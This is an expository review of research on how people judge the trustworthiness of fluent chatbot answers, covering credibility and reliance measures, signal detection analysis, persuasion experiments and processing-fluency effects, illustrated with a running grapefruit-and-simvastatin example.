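# How people judge the trustworthiness of fluent machine-written answers, and what narrative framing does to that judgement

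## Why readers judge an answer by how it is written

Large language models are computer programs that write text in reply to a request. They learn which words tend to follow which from huge collections of human writing. People now ask them about medicines, tax returns, homework and the news. Their answers are nearly always grammatical and orderly, even when they are false. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists study how readers decide whether to believe such text, and how much the writing affects that decision.

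A woman who drinks grapefruit juice at breakfast and has just been prescribed simvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, might ask two chatbots whether she can keep drinking the juice. The first says that grapefruit disables a gut enzyme that normally breaks down part of the drug, so too much of it reaches her blood and may damage her muscles. It advises her to give up the juice. The second also describes the enzyme, but says that the effect wears off in a few hours, so she can drink juice in the morning and take her tablet at night. This is wrong, because the gut needs a day or more to replace the enzyme. Both answers are three tidy paragraphs long and show no hesitation. She can see that they disagree, but she is not a pharmacologist, and nothing in the writing shows her which one is wrong.

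### Credibility, trust, reliance and persuasion

Credibility is her judgement that a message or its source is believable. If she had read the two answers a week apart, she might have found both credible. Trust goes further. It is her willingness to depend on a source when she has something to lose by being wrong. This idea comes from a 1995 definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor that party, which *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) quotes. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) treats risk as a prerequisite for trust in an AI system. If she had asked about grapefruit out of idle curiosity, she could have found an answer credible without having to trust it.

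Reliance concerns what the reader does, in this case whether she pours the juice tomorrow, while persuasion concerns a change in what she thinks. In *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of studies released up to October 2025, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues reserve the word "persuasion" for an intentional attempt to change someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a chosen direction. A chatbot explaining a drug interaction may serve no such purpose, but researchers can still measure its persuasive effect, which is the change in belief or attitude that a message causes, usually expressed in percentage points relative to a control group.

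A reader can have one of these without another. Suppose the woman had always assumed that a gap of twelve hours was enough. The wrong answer then doesn't persuade her, since she already believed it, but she finds it credible and acts on it. Or suppose she doubts both chatbots, but the pharmacy is shut and breakfast is on the table, so she follows one of them anyway. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) calls this "reliance without trust". A reader can also find an argument compelling without changing her opinion, as Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*.

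Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, found the split between trust and reliance in interviews with eight computer science graduate students, who compared human and machine explanations of electrical engineering problems. The students thought highly of their teaching assistants but avoided asking them questions for fear of looking incompetent. They doubted the accuracy of AI but used it a great deal, and one said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Eight volunteers' accounts of their own habits can show that this pattern occurs, but not how common it is. Still, the pattern suggests that asking people how much they trust a system is a poor way to learn how they use it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and reached a similar view, that measures of trust do not show whether people follow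 AI advice when they should.

### Why good writing used to be evidence

A reader who goes by the quality of the prose is not being foolish, or was not until recently. To write a clear page on drug interactions, a person generally had to know something about drug interactions and spend an afternoon on it. The economist Michael Spence described in 1973 how a costly act can carry information of this sort. The act has to cost less for people who have the quality in question than for people who lack it. Let *b* be what a writer gains from looking knowledgeable, *c*<sub>K</sub> the cost of a polished page to someone who knows the subject, and *c*<sub>N</sub> the cost to someone who does not. Polished prose separates the two groups as long as

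*c*<sub>K</sub> < *b* < *c*<sub>N</sub>,

because only people who know the subject will find the page worth the trouble. A language model pushes both costs close to zero. Both then lie below *b*, and everyone hands in a polished page.

For the reader this is a matter of odds. Good prose should multiply her odds that an answer is right by the ratio

P(polished | right) / P(polished | wrong).

To use invented numbers, if nine in ten right answers used to be well written but only three in ten wrong ones were, good writing tripled the odds that an answer was right. Once nearly all answers are well written, right or wrong, good writing barely changes those odds.

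Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, traced this change on Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off coding jobs and freelancers apply with a short written proposal and a price. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click data to measure how long the applicant had spent on it. Before language models spread, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored helped an applicant as much as cutting the price by $26, on bids that ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because applicants who tailored their proposals well tended to have put in more effort, and those who put in more effort were more likely to finish the job. After language models spread, a well-tailored proposal no longer predicted whether the freelancer would complete the work. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the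 better-tailored ones tended to have taken less effort.

Employers became willing to pay much less for a tailored proposal. They stopped paying for a signal that had become empty, but had nothing to replace it. Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without any written signal, and employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Their economic model describes an extreme case in which proposals carry no information, but it shows that readers can stop being swayed by polished writing and still be worse judges than before.

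Complex writing used to be a sign of quality in science, but this seems to have reversed for papers written with machine help. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, and scored their writing for complexity, meaning long sentences and long words. Among recent papers with no trace of machine help, more complex writing went with a better chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue, but it went with a worse chance among papers that their detector flagged as machine-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

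Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim to have found the cause. Authors chose whether to use a model, and the detector works from abstracts alone and almost certainly misses people who heavily edit the model's text. The data also stop in June 2024. Complexity also differs from the smoothness of the simvastatin answers, since a dense paper can impress a reviewer precisely because it is hard to read.

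Both studies concern human authors who may or may not have had help. The argument should apply more strongly to chatbots, because a chatbot can write a wrong answer as easily as a right one, and there is no author whose effort the prose could reflect.

### Weighing arguments and relying on cues

Long before chatbots existed, psychologists had proposed explanations for why people rely on such signs. In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model and Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model, a message can persuade a reader in two ways. The reader may weigh the arguments, or she may rely on cues, which are features she can notice at a glance and use in place of an assessment, such as the writer's credentials or a confident tone. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2012) explain that readers need both the ability and the motivation to weigh arguments but can rely on cues without either.

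In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) gave people a persuasive message containing either two or six arguments, from a likable or an unlikable communicator. People who expected to discuss the topic at a later session changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the communicator's likability made no difference. People who expected to discuss a different topic were persuaded more by the likable communicator, and the number of arguments hardly mattered. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) cited two earlier experiments in which the source's credibility also mattered more when people were less involved.

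Cues such as a source's credibility can still influence people who care about the question. *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994) reports an experiment in which source credibility alone determined people's attitudes when the task mattered little to them, however strong or weak the message was. When the task mattered and the message was clear, only the arguments determined their attitudes. But when the message was ambiguous, even people who cared about the task interpreted the arguments in light of who had supposedly written them.

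*Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) lists fluent language and an authoritative tone among the cues that trigger uncritical acceptance. A model can supply both in any answer, so a reader who relies on them can be expected to accept wrong answers about as readily as right ones. Higher stakes will not necessarily prevent this. The woman with the simvastatin cares a great deal, but she cannot judge how fast a gut enzyme recovers, so she still relies on the cues. Bailey (2025), in *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility*, writes that many readers already take fluency as a proxy for truth. That is an opinion piece, and only experiments can show how strongly readers do this.

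Judging an answer by its arguments should be safer for a reader who knows the subject, but it can still fail when a model gives many reasons and most of them are good. Nearly everything in the morning-and-night answer is true, and the error comes from one false premise about timing. Someone who follows the reasoning step by step may end up more convinced than someone who skims it.

Carrillo and colleagues had 770 Italian adults hold four weekly conversations with a chatbot about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety over mathematics. The participants most open to persuasion trusted language models more. They also scored higher on need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. This suggests that they weren't relying on cues alone, since one would then expect them to score lower. But participants rated their own change of opinion, and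 the result does not show whether cues or careful thought persuaded any of them.

Some psychologists doubt that there are two routes. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) argued for a single one, in which readers treat both cues and arguments as evidence and apply rules of the form "if this, then probably that", such as "experts are usually right" or "clear writers know their subject". The dispute affects what would help the reader of a polished wrong answer. She needs to think harder if there are two routes, but if there is only one, she may be thinking well with an outdated rule. The employers on Freelancer.com seem to have dropped such a rule once it stopped working.

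### How often the models are right

The cue does more harm the more often polished answers are wrong. In late 2026 the leading models are right most of the time, but less dependably than one good answer would suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can solve, such as counting the objects in a picture or following a strict formatting rule. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times, without search or other tools. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when Kelly and colleagues calculated how often a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly on four tries each, sixteen tries in all.

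If a model missed 3% of tries at random, it would get sixteen in a row right only about 61% of the time (0.97<sup>16</sup>). The actual figure is much higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Across the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right. Asking again can therefore expose some errors, but others will recur unchanged every time.

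The wrong answers usually carried no warning either. An AI judge found that 39% of the wrong answers from Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives, compared with 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's. A second judge found lower rates. Kelly and colleagues did not label the correct answers in this way, so nobody can tell from their data whether hedged answers are more likely to be wrong.

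These scores are harsh in one respect, because a question was included only if at least one model got it wrong. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and on text-only families the nine best models scored 83% to 97% by the sixteen-try standard. People working with pen and paper got 90.8% of the original questions right. The test doesn't give an error rate for questions that take specialist knowledge, like the one about simvastatin.

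Even so, when models are this accurate, a reader loses a lot by rejecting all their answers. At 97% accuracy, a reader who rejects a hundred answers loses 97 good ones to avoid three bad ones. Raees and Papangelis call the rejection of correct advice under-reliance, and they treat it as a failure just as they do overreliance, the acceptance of wrong advice. The two failures may not be equally harmful, and one bad answer about a medicine may outweigh the loss of many good ones. But a reader who accepts everything shows no skill either. She would be right 97 times in a hundred, and she would still believe the wrong answer about grapefruit and drink the juice. She needs discernment, the ability to accept the right answer about grapefruit and reject the wrong one when both are equally well written.

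## How credibility, reliance and persuasion are measured

Whether a study finds that good writing misleads readers depends partly on what it measures, and studies that seem to disagree have sometimes measured different things. Suppose an experimenter polishes the wording of a set of chatbot answers, some right and some wrong. Readers may rate the polished answers as more credible but follow them no more often. Or they may follow all of them more often, and so take more good advice and more bad advice.

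### Asking readers what they think

The simplest method is a questionnaire. To measure credibility, researchers typically ask readers to rate from 1 to 7 how far they agree that an answer is accurate, or that its author knows the subject. To measure trust, they can choose among many ready-made scales. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) lists one by Rotter for trust in people generally, one by Rempel for trust between partners in close relationships, and one by Jian for trust in automated systems.

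*Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro and Veltri, 2025) introduces a six-question scale of trust in language models, tested on 1,000 people in the United States. The questions fall into two groups, "closeness with LLMs" and "reliance on LLMs". The second name can mislead, because the questions record self-reports, not behaviour. People who had never used a language model scored lower than users, so a difference in scores between two groups of readers may reflect their prior experience rather than the text they read.

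A trust score also has no correct value. A reader's rating of 6 out of 7 may be sensible for a chatbot that is right 97% of the time and reckless for one that is right half the time, but the questionnaire records the same score for both.

In many studies, readers instead rate how convincing or well argued a message is. Noels and colleagues classify such ratings as proxies for persuasion. They describe experiments by Matz and colleagues in which tailoring messages to readers' personalities sometimes raised the sums that people would pay or donate, but less consistently than it raised ratings of persuasiveness. In work by Böhm and colleagues, readers who learned that an AI had written some advice thought its author less competent, but were just as willing to follow it. Ratings pose a further problem in studies of writing style, because a reader who is asked whether an answer is "well argued"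 may only be reporting that she liked the prose.

Studies of stories also measure transportation, a reader's absorption in a story. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock published the standard questionnaire for it in 2000. After reading, people rate from memory, on a scale of 1 to 7, how well statements describe them, such as that they could picture the events or wanted to know how the story ended. A statement about the ending makes little sense for a page of statistics, so the questionnaire is better for comparing two stories than for comparing a story with a list of facts. If absorbed readers believe the message more, this may be because people are more easily absorbed in stories they already agree with.

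Counterarguing means thinking of objections while reading. Researchers often measure it by asking people to list the thoughts they had, and coders then count those that dispute the message. Others ask readers directly whether they looked for flaws, or have them circle passages that seemed false. A low count is hard to interpret because the reader may have been too absorbed to object, may have agreed from the start, or may have barely read the text.

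### Watching what readers do

Researchers measure reliance by what readers decide. The crudest measure is agreement, the share of cases in which a reader's final answer matches the machine's. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had people answer multiple-choice questions after reading a language model's answer and explanation, and 82% of their choices matched the model's. Some of those people would have picked the same option unaided, but agreement still counts them as relying on the model.

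To avoid this, researchers can have the reader answer once before she sees the advice and once after. The switch fraction is then the share of initial disagreements in which she changes to the advised answer. For numerical answers there is a finer measure:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial).

Suppose the woman with the simvastatin guesses that her gut enzyme recovers in 12 hours, a chatbot gives a figure of 48, and she settles on 30. Her weight of advice is (30 − 12)/(48 − 12) = 0.5, which means she moved halfway from her guess to the chatbot's figure. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 that she adopted it in full. If a worse chatbot had given a figure of 4 hours and she had settled on 8, her weight would again be 0.5, although she would have moved away from the truth. The formula also divides by zero when her first guess equals the advice, and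 gives erratic values when the two are close.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that all these measures are poorly suited to chatbots. Researchers developed them for systems that output a single label or number, such as "malignant" or "benign". A chatbot's answer may contain a sound explanation and a bad recommendation. The woman might accept the account of the enzyme, doubt the part about timing, ask two more questions and then drink half a glass. There is no single moment in that exchange when she takes or refuses the advice.

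Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking how much of the model's text the user keeps in their final text, whether they click on the sources, and how their position changes from turn to turn. They also suggest planting errors in the answers and comparing how often people rely on an answer with how often it is correct. Finally, they propose defining overreliance by outcome, as relying on the model and failing to reach one's goal. This definition helps with questions that have no agreed answer, such as whether to change career, but it would also count someone who followed good advice and had bad luck as overreliant.

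### Asking how sure readers are

Readers can also estimate the probability that an answer is right. Steyvers and colleagues collected such estimates from 301 people, each of whom judged 40 answers without seeing how confident the model was. They compared the estimates with whether the answers were right in two ways.

The first was calibration error. The researcher sorts the judgements into bands by confidence, finds the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more judgements in them:

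calibration error = Σ (*n*<sub>m</sub>/*N*) × |confidence<sub>m</sub> − accuracy<sub>m</sub>|,

where *n*<sub>m</sub> is the number of judgements in band *m* and *N* is the total. Say a reader puts 90% on 60 answers, of which 42 (70%) are right, and 50% on another 40, of which 22 (55%) are right. Her calibration error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. The bars in the formula discard the sign, so this figure mixes overconfidence about the 60 answers with slight underconfidence about the 40. Forty judgements are also too few to fill the bands, and Steyvers and colleagues therefore calculated the error for whole groups of readers.

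The second measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly picked right answer received more confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. A reader who guesses scores 0.5, and one who always puts more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones scores 1.

A reader can score perfectly on either calibration error or AUC and badly on the other. If 70% of a model's answers are right, a reader who reports 70% confidence in every answer has a calibration error of zero but an AUC no better than chance. A reader who reports 99% confidence in every right answer and 98% in every wrong one has a perfect AUC but is far too confident in the wrong answers.

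The calibration gap is the difference between the readers' calibration error and the model's. Steyvers and colleagues found a wide gap, but its size depends on which questions the experimenter picks. They chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. A reader who expected 80% accuracy from one of these models would look badly overconfident on these questions and might look underconfident on easier ones.

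### Separating discernment from readiness to accept

Often the reader either accepts or rejects an answer. Signal detection theory uses two rates to separate discernment from response bias in these decisions. The hit rate *H* is the share of right answers that the reader accepts, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of wrong answers that she accepts.

The theory assumes that every answer seems right to her to some degree. Right answers seem more so on average, but the two kinds overlap, and each follows a bell curve of the same width. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is *d*′ (pronounced "d prime"). She accepts an answer if it seems right enough to pass her threshold, *c*, which lies at zero when it is midway between the centres. It follows that

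*H* = Φ(*d*′/2 − *c*) and *F* = Φ(−*d*′/2 − *c*),

where Φ turns a position on a standard bell curve into the share of the curve below it. Let *z* be the reverse operation, from share to position. Applying *z* to both equations and then subtracting or adding them gives

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]/2.

A *d*′ of zero means the person judging accepts right and wrong answers equally often. A negative *c* means they lean towards accepting answers, and a positive *c* means they lean towards rejecting them.

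Suppose readers judge 50 correct answers and 50 incorrect ones, and an editor then polishes the prose of all 100 without changing the content.

| | Before polishing | After polishing |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 40 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 30 of 50 | 38 of 50 |
| *z*(*H*) | 0.84 | 1.28 |
| *z*(*F*) | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| *d*′ | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| *c* | −0.55 | −0.99 |
| Correct decisions | 60% | 57% |

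Readers accept 83 answers instead of 70, but they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An experimenter would have reported that polish helps readers if the test had used only right answers, or that it deceives them if the test had used only wrong ones. For comparison, *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* gives an example in which people also accept 80% of the good items but only 40% of the bad ones, giving a *d*′ of 1.095.

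The fall from 60% to 57% comes from the even split between right and wrong answers. If 97% of the answers had been right, the same change in behaviour would have raised correct decisions from about 79% to 88%. Polish does more good than harm when more than about 62% of the answers are right, if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, derive the general rule that a neutral threshold is best when the person and the machine are equally accurate, and that otherwise the threshold should favour the more accurate one. Percentages of correct decisions therefore do not carry over to experiments with a different share of wrong answers, whereas *d*′ and *c* can.

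A report that polish "did not change discernment" is weak evidence if it rests on few judgements, because small samples give imprecise estimates of *d*′. With 50 answers of each kind, the standard error in this example is about 0.3 for *d*′ and 0.15 for *c*. An experiment of this size could just about detect the shift in *c*, but could easily miss a real drop of 0.3 in *d*′.

*z* is infinite when a reader accepts every right answer, so perfect scores need a correction. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, used a common one that adds half a hit and one extra trial. Fifty out of 50 then becomes 50.5/51, and *z* is 2.33. Confidence ratings mostly avoid this problem because they rank the answers without needing a threshold. *Represented but misread* (2026) converts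 them to *d*′ with the formula *d*′ = √2 × *z*(AUC). A *d*′ of 0.59 means an AUC of about 0.66, so a reader with that score would favour the right answer in about two out of three pairs of right and wrong answers.

Signal detection has changed how researchers read studies of online games that teach players the tricks of fake news. Early studies of these games, which include *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, found that players became better at spotting false headlines. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed those studies in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*. They found that when the true and false items were comparable, players had only become more inclined to call any headline false. According to Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, a second team collected new data the following year and repeated the claim. A review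 of such games, *Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions*, notes that researchers still disagree about whether they build discernment or general scepticism.

The same formulas can give different results depending on which decisions are included. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets in which 1,229 people judged such things as skin lesions, suspect videos and hotel reviews, with and without a machine's advice. Their analysis included only cases in which the person initially disagreed with the machine. In those cases, people adopted right advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time, which gives a *c* of about +0.63 and makes them look stubborn. But they had initially agreed with the machine in about two thirds of all cases. If nobody abandoned an answer the machine had just confirmed, the same averages imply that people ended up agreeing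 with about 82% of its right answers and 55% of its wrong ones. That gives a *c* of about −0.5 across all cases, which makes the same people look credulous. A study of switching and a study of final agreement could therefore correctly report opposite findings about them.

### Measuring a change of attitude

Many questions have no right answer to accept, such as whether a city should charge drivers to enter the centre. Here researchers measure persuasive effect. Readers mark their position from 0 to 100, read a message and mark it again, while a control group reads something irrelevant. The effect is the difference between the two groups' changes:

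effect = (after − before)<sub>message</sub> − (after − before)<sub>control</sub>.

If scores rise from 48 to 57 among people who read the message and from 48 to 50 in the control group, the effect is 7 points. The control group's change is subtracted because people's answers shift a little when they are asked the same question twice.

*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) used this method with 7,996 readers. Each read five paragraphs on different political propositions. Four were arguments written by people or by an AI, and the fifth was an off-topic control text. Three questions measured each attitude, which reduces the noise from any single question. The researchers counted a change as positive if it went in the direction the paragraph argued for, and used independent ratings to determine that direction.

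Some studies don't measure people's views beforehand and only compare groups afterwards. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment by Goldstein and colleagues in which 24.4% of people who had read nothing agreed with a propaganda claim, compared with 43.5% of those who had read an article by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. This difference of 19 percentage points is in the share of people who agreed, so it isn't comparable with 19 points on an attitude scale. If everyone moved from 45 to 55 on a 100-point scale, the average would rise by 10 points, while the share of people above the midpoint would rise from 0% to 100%.

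Measuring attitudes beforehand makes an experiment more precise, because each reader serves as her own baseline. It may also alert her to what the experiment is about, and she may stick to her first answer to look consistent. Most studies measure attitudes again within minutes, and Noels and colleagues found few that contacted people again later. The size of a persuasive effect also doesn't show whether readers were right to change their minds, since a message that introduces a mistake can shift attitudes as much as one that corrects a mistake.

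### Separating the writing from the content

None of these measures can show that the writing caused an effect if the content also changed. When someone asks a language model to improve an answer, it usually adds reasons and examples, so readers who prefer the new version may be responding to an extra argument or to the length. Experimenters therefore have to keep the claims and evidence the same in both versions and the lengths about equal. Researchers have also done this with persuasive messages written by GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model.

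Adjusting statistically for differences in length and readability after an experiment is a poor substitute for keeping them constant. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports an experiment that varied how warm a chatbot's answers were and how closely they fitted the user's situation. Length and readability changed too. When the researchers added readability to their statistical model, the effect of warmth on its own was no longer significant. Warm answers may have persuaded people only because they were easier to read. Alternatively, simple sentences may be part of what makes an answer warm, in which case the adjustment removed part of the effect being studied. The researchers concluded that their data could not separate these explanations.

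Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested language models rather than people, but experimenters with human readers could borrow most of their design. They showed each model a picture, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. They then added an explanation supporting the answer and kept everything else the same. The instructions set the length of each explanation at 80 to 100 words. Of the 180 answers in the main set, 84 were right and 96 wrong, and every type of explanation accompanied both kinds, which makes it possible to calculate *d*′ and *c*. Otherwise, polished answers might also be right more often, and a reader would have good reason to favour them.

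Cai and colleagues also included two controls. One was a passage of empty phrases about "key visual elements", and the other was an explanation borrowed from a different question. Four people rated a sample of the texts without knowing which were controls. They gave the genuine explanations about 4.5 out of 5 for coherence and the controls 1.9, which confirms that the manipulation worked. But they also rated the controls less readable, at 3.7 against 4.75, so any difference in how people respond to the genuine explanations and the controls could reflect coherence, readability or both. An experiment meant to vary only ease of reading needs a similar check, to confirm that readers notice the difference in ease but find the arguments equally strong.

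A convincing experiment also needs many texts in each condition. If readers see only one polished answer and one plain one, a peculiarity of either text can be mistaken for an effect of polish. Suppose the persuasiveness of texts in the same style varies with a standard deviation of 3 points. With one text per style, the comparison between styles has a standard error of about 3 × √2 = 4.2 points from this variation alone, and recruiting more readers will not reduce it. With 100 texts per style, it falls to about 0.4. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* used 800 paragraphs for this purpose.

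### Why a prompt changes several things at once

Researchers often create the texts they study by telling a model to "be persuasive" or "tell a story". This saves a lot of work, but the instruction specifies only the goal, so the model may change any feature of the text to meet it. Noels and colleagues cite work by Pauli and colleagues in which asking models to be more or less persuasive changed the length of the text as well as its persuasiveness.

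*On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a prompt for what it calls the fluency effect. The prompt specifies clear, rhythmic and memorable language, repetition of the key message if necessary, and a long paragraph that is "emotionally effective". Repetition and emotion can each make a claim more believable on their own, so if such a text persuades people, the result doesn't show that fluency was the cause.

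Asking for a story is likely to change even more. The model has to invent a person and a sequence of events, and if the length is fixed, it will probably drop some facts to fit them in. If the story then persuades less than a list of evidence, the cause may be the narrative form or having less evidence. The same ambiguity affects the 76,977-person persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which storytelling was one of eight prompted strategies.

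Even a neutral instruction to paraphrase can have unintended effects on style. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) compared human persuasive texts with paraphrases by GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. The paraphrases had a more varied vocabulary (by 0.92 standard deviations), repeated words less (by 0.75) and contained more commas and dashes.

Two methods from computer science try to deal with this. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) defines the isolated effect of a feature as its average effect over all the ways the rest of the text could vary. For example, if a text with factual errors is also inflammatory, anger caused by its tone would look like an effect of the errors in a simple comparison. The estimate is valid only if the researcher describes the rest of the language well enough. *RATE* (2024) takes a more practical approach to texts that a model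 has rewritten. It has the model rewrite each text, then rewrite the result back, and it compares the two rewrites. Because both contain traces of machine rewriting, much of the unwanted change should cancel out. The method cannot remove changes that come from the instruction itself, such as facts dropped to make room for a story.

### Language models in place of human readers

Some researchers use language models in place of human readers, who are slow and must be paid. This substitution is tempting in studies of writing style, where a proper design may need hundreds of texts and thousands of judgements.

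Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, studied that question using data from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The poster awards a mark called a delta to any reply that changes their view. Chen and colleagues collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. Eight models, each playing the part of the poster, read every reply separately and decided whether it would have changed their view.

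The models agreed with the posters only slightly better than chance. Chen and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, which is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Exactly half the replies had earned a delta, so chance agreement was 50%. The best model, GPT-5.5, had a kappa of 0.178, which means it matched the posters on about 59% of replies. The worst, GPT-4o-mini, matched them on about 54%.

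The models differed widely, but mostly in how readily they were persuaded. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accepted 84% of the replies that had persuaded the poster and 75% of those that had not. GLM-4.7 accepted 38% and 27%. By the formulas above, the two models have almost the same *d*′, about 0.31 and 0.32, while *c* is −0.84 for the first and +0.46 for the second. Chen and colleagues also asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers. For Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, this change of wording moved *c* from −0.84 to +0.83 but lowered *d*′ only from 0.31 to 0.23. A researcher could therefore make the same arguments appear much more or less persuasive by rephrasing the prompt.

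The models also responded to different features of the text than people did. Longer replies and replies with links did better with both, but people were more often persuaded by replies that brought in new material, and models by replies that stayed close to the original post. Confident words such as "certainly" were associated with success among people but made no reliable difference to the models. An experimenter who used these models to study expressed confidence would probably miss human readers' response to it. Chen and colleagues also found that models gave too little weight to purely emotional appeals, but there were only about 60 such replies.

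The test is hard in some ways, because each delta records the reaction of one person and the models had no information about that person. A human stranger would also guess wrong fairly often. Some posters who gave no delta at first were persuaded later in the conversation. The models might still predict the average reader's reaction better than an individual's. However, the differences in which features mattered appear across thousands of replies, so averaging would not remove them.

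Models may also serve as judges of whether an answer is true, but Cai and colleagues found that supporting explanations led them to accept more wrong answers. Without an explanation, the 14 models tested rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. With a plain supporting explanation they rejected 29.7%, and explanations written with persuasion techniques had about the same effect. The models also rejected fewer right answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. As in the worked example, *c* fell, by 0.39, with no clear change in *d*′. Overall accuracy dropped by less than two points because the extra right answers accepted nearly offset the extra wrong ones. Even on easy questions, which the models could answer correctly 93% of the time on their own, persuasive explanations cut their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

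The effect varied between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna did not become more accepting in the main test, though Luna did on a second set of questions. Instructions to be conservative raised one model's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points and slightly lowered another's. A researcher who relies on a model to mark answers should test that model on answers already known to be right or wrong, with and without explanations. Otherwise, better-explained answers may get higher accuracy scores without being more accurate.

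No people judged the answers in this experiment, so the results may not describe human readers, even though the models behaved as one might expect people to. The ChangeMyView results show that models and people can have similar rates of acceptance for different reasons.

Comparisons with real behaviour give similar results. Noels and colleagues report that Durmus and colleagues found a poor correlation between models' scores for persuasiveness and actual changes in people's attitudes. In a study by Doudkin and colleagues, simulated users predicted that personalised chatbots would make people's behaviour greener, but real users changed no more than those who had an ordinary chatbot. The exception in the survey is a scoring model that Kong and colleagues trained on records of whether debtors had repaid after a conversation. Its scores closely matched human experts' ratings, but building it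 required data on what real people had done.

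## How ease of reading affects belief

The wrong answer about grapefruit was easy to read, and psychologists have a theory about why that could make it more believable. Features such as short words or clear type let a reader take in a text quickly. She experiences this as a feeling of ease, which researchers call processing fluency. Because she is judging whether the answer is right, she mistakes the feeling for a reaction to its content. She concludes that the claim is probably true, or that whoever wrote it knows the subject.

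The feeling of ease can mislead people because it has many causes. Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, list strong contrast between letters and background, readable handwriting, legible fonts, clear sound and a familiar accent, none of which affects whether a claim is true. But a sound argument is also easier to follow than a muddled one, so ease is sometimes informative. According to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, people notice their feelings more readily than the causes of those feelings, so they treat ease as a sign of truth in both cases.

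Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, say that people learn to associate ease of processing with truth because the two often go together in everyday life. A fact has one true version and any number of false ones, and people mostly tell each other what they believe, so listeners tend to hear the true version most often and find it easiest to process. Some psychologists add a step, arguing that an easy statement feels familiar and that readers believe it because of that familiarity.

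### Legible statements and repeated statements

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested the theory by showing 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Half were about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some were in red or blue, which were easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. The students accepted the harder-to-read statements at chance level and the easier ones more often than that. A statement's colour has no bearing on whether it is true, so ease of reading alone seemed to cause the difference.

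The effect Reber and Schwarz found was small. *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello, 2016) compares ease that comes from colour with ease that comes from repetition. In its review of earlier experiments, it reports Reber and Schwarz's effect as *d* = 0.13, where *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If readers accept half of a set of statements, a shift of this size in how true the statements seem would raise that share to about 55%.

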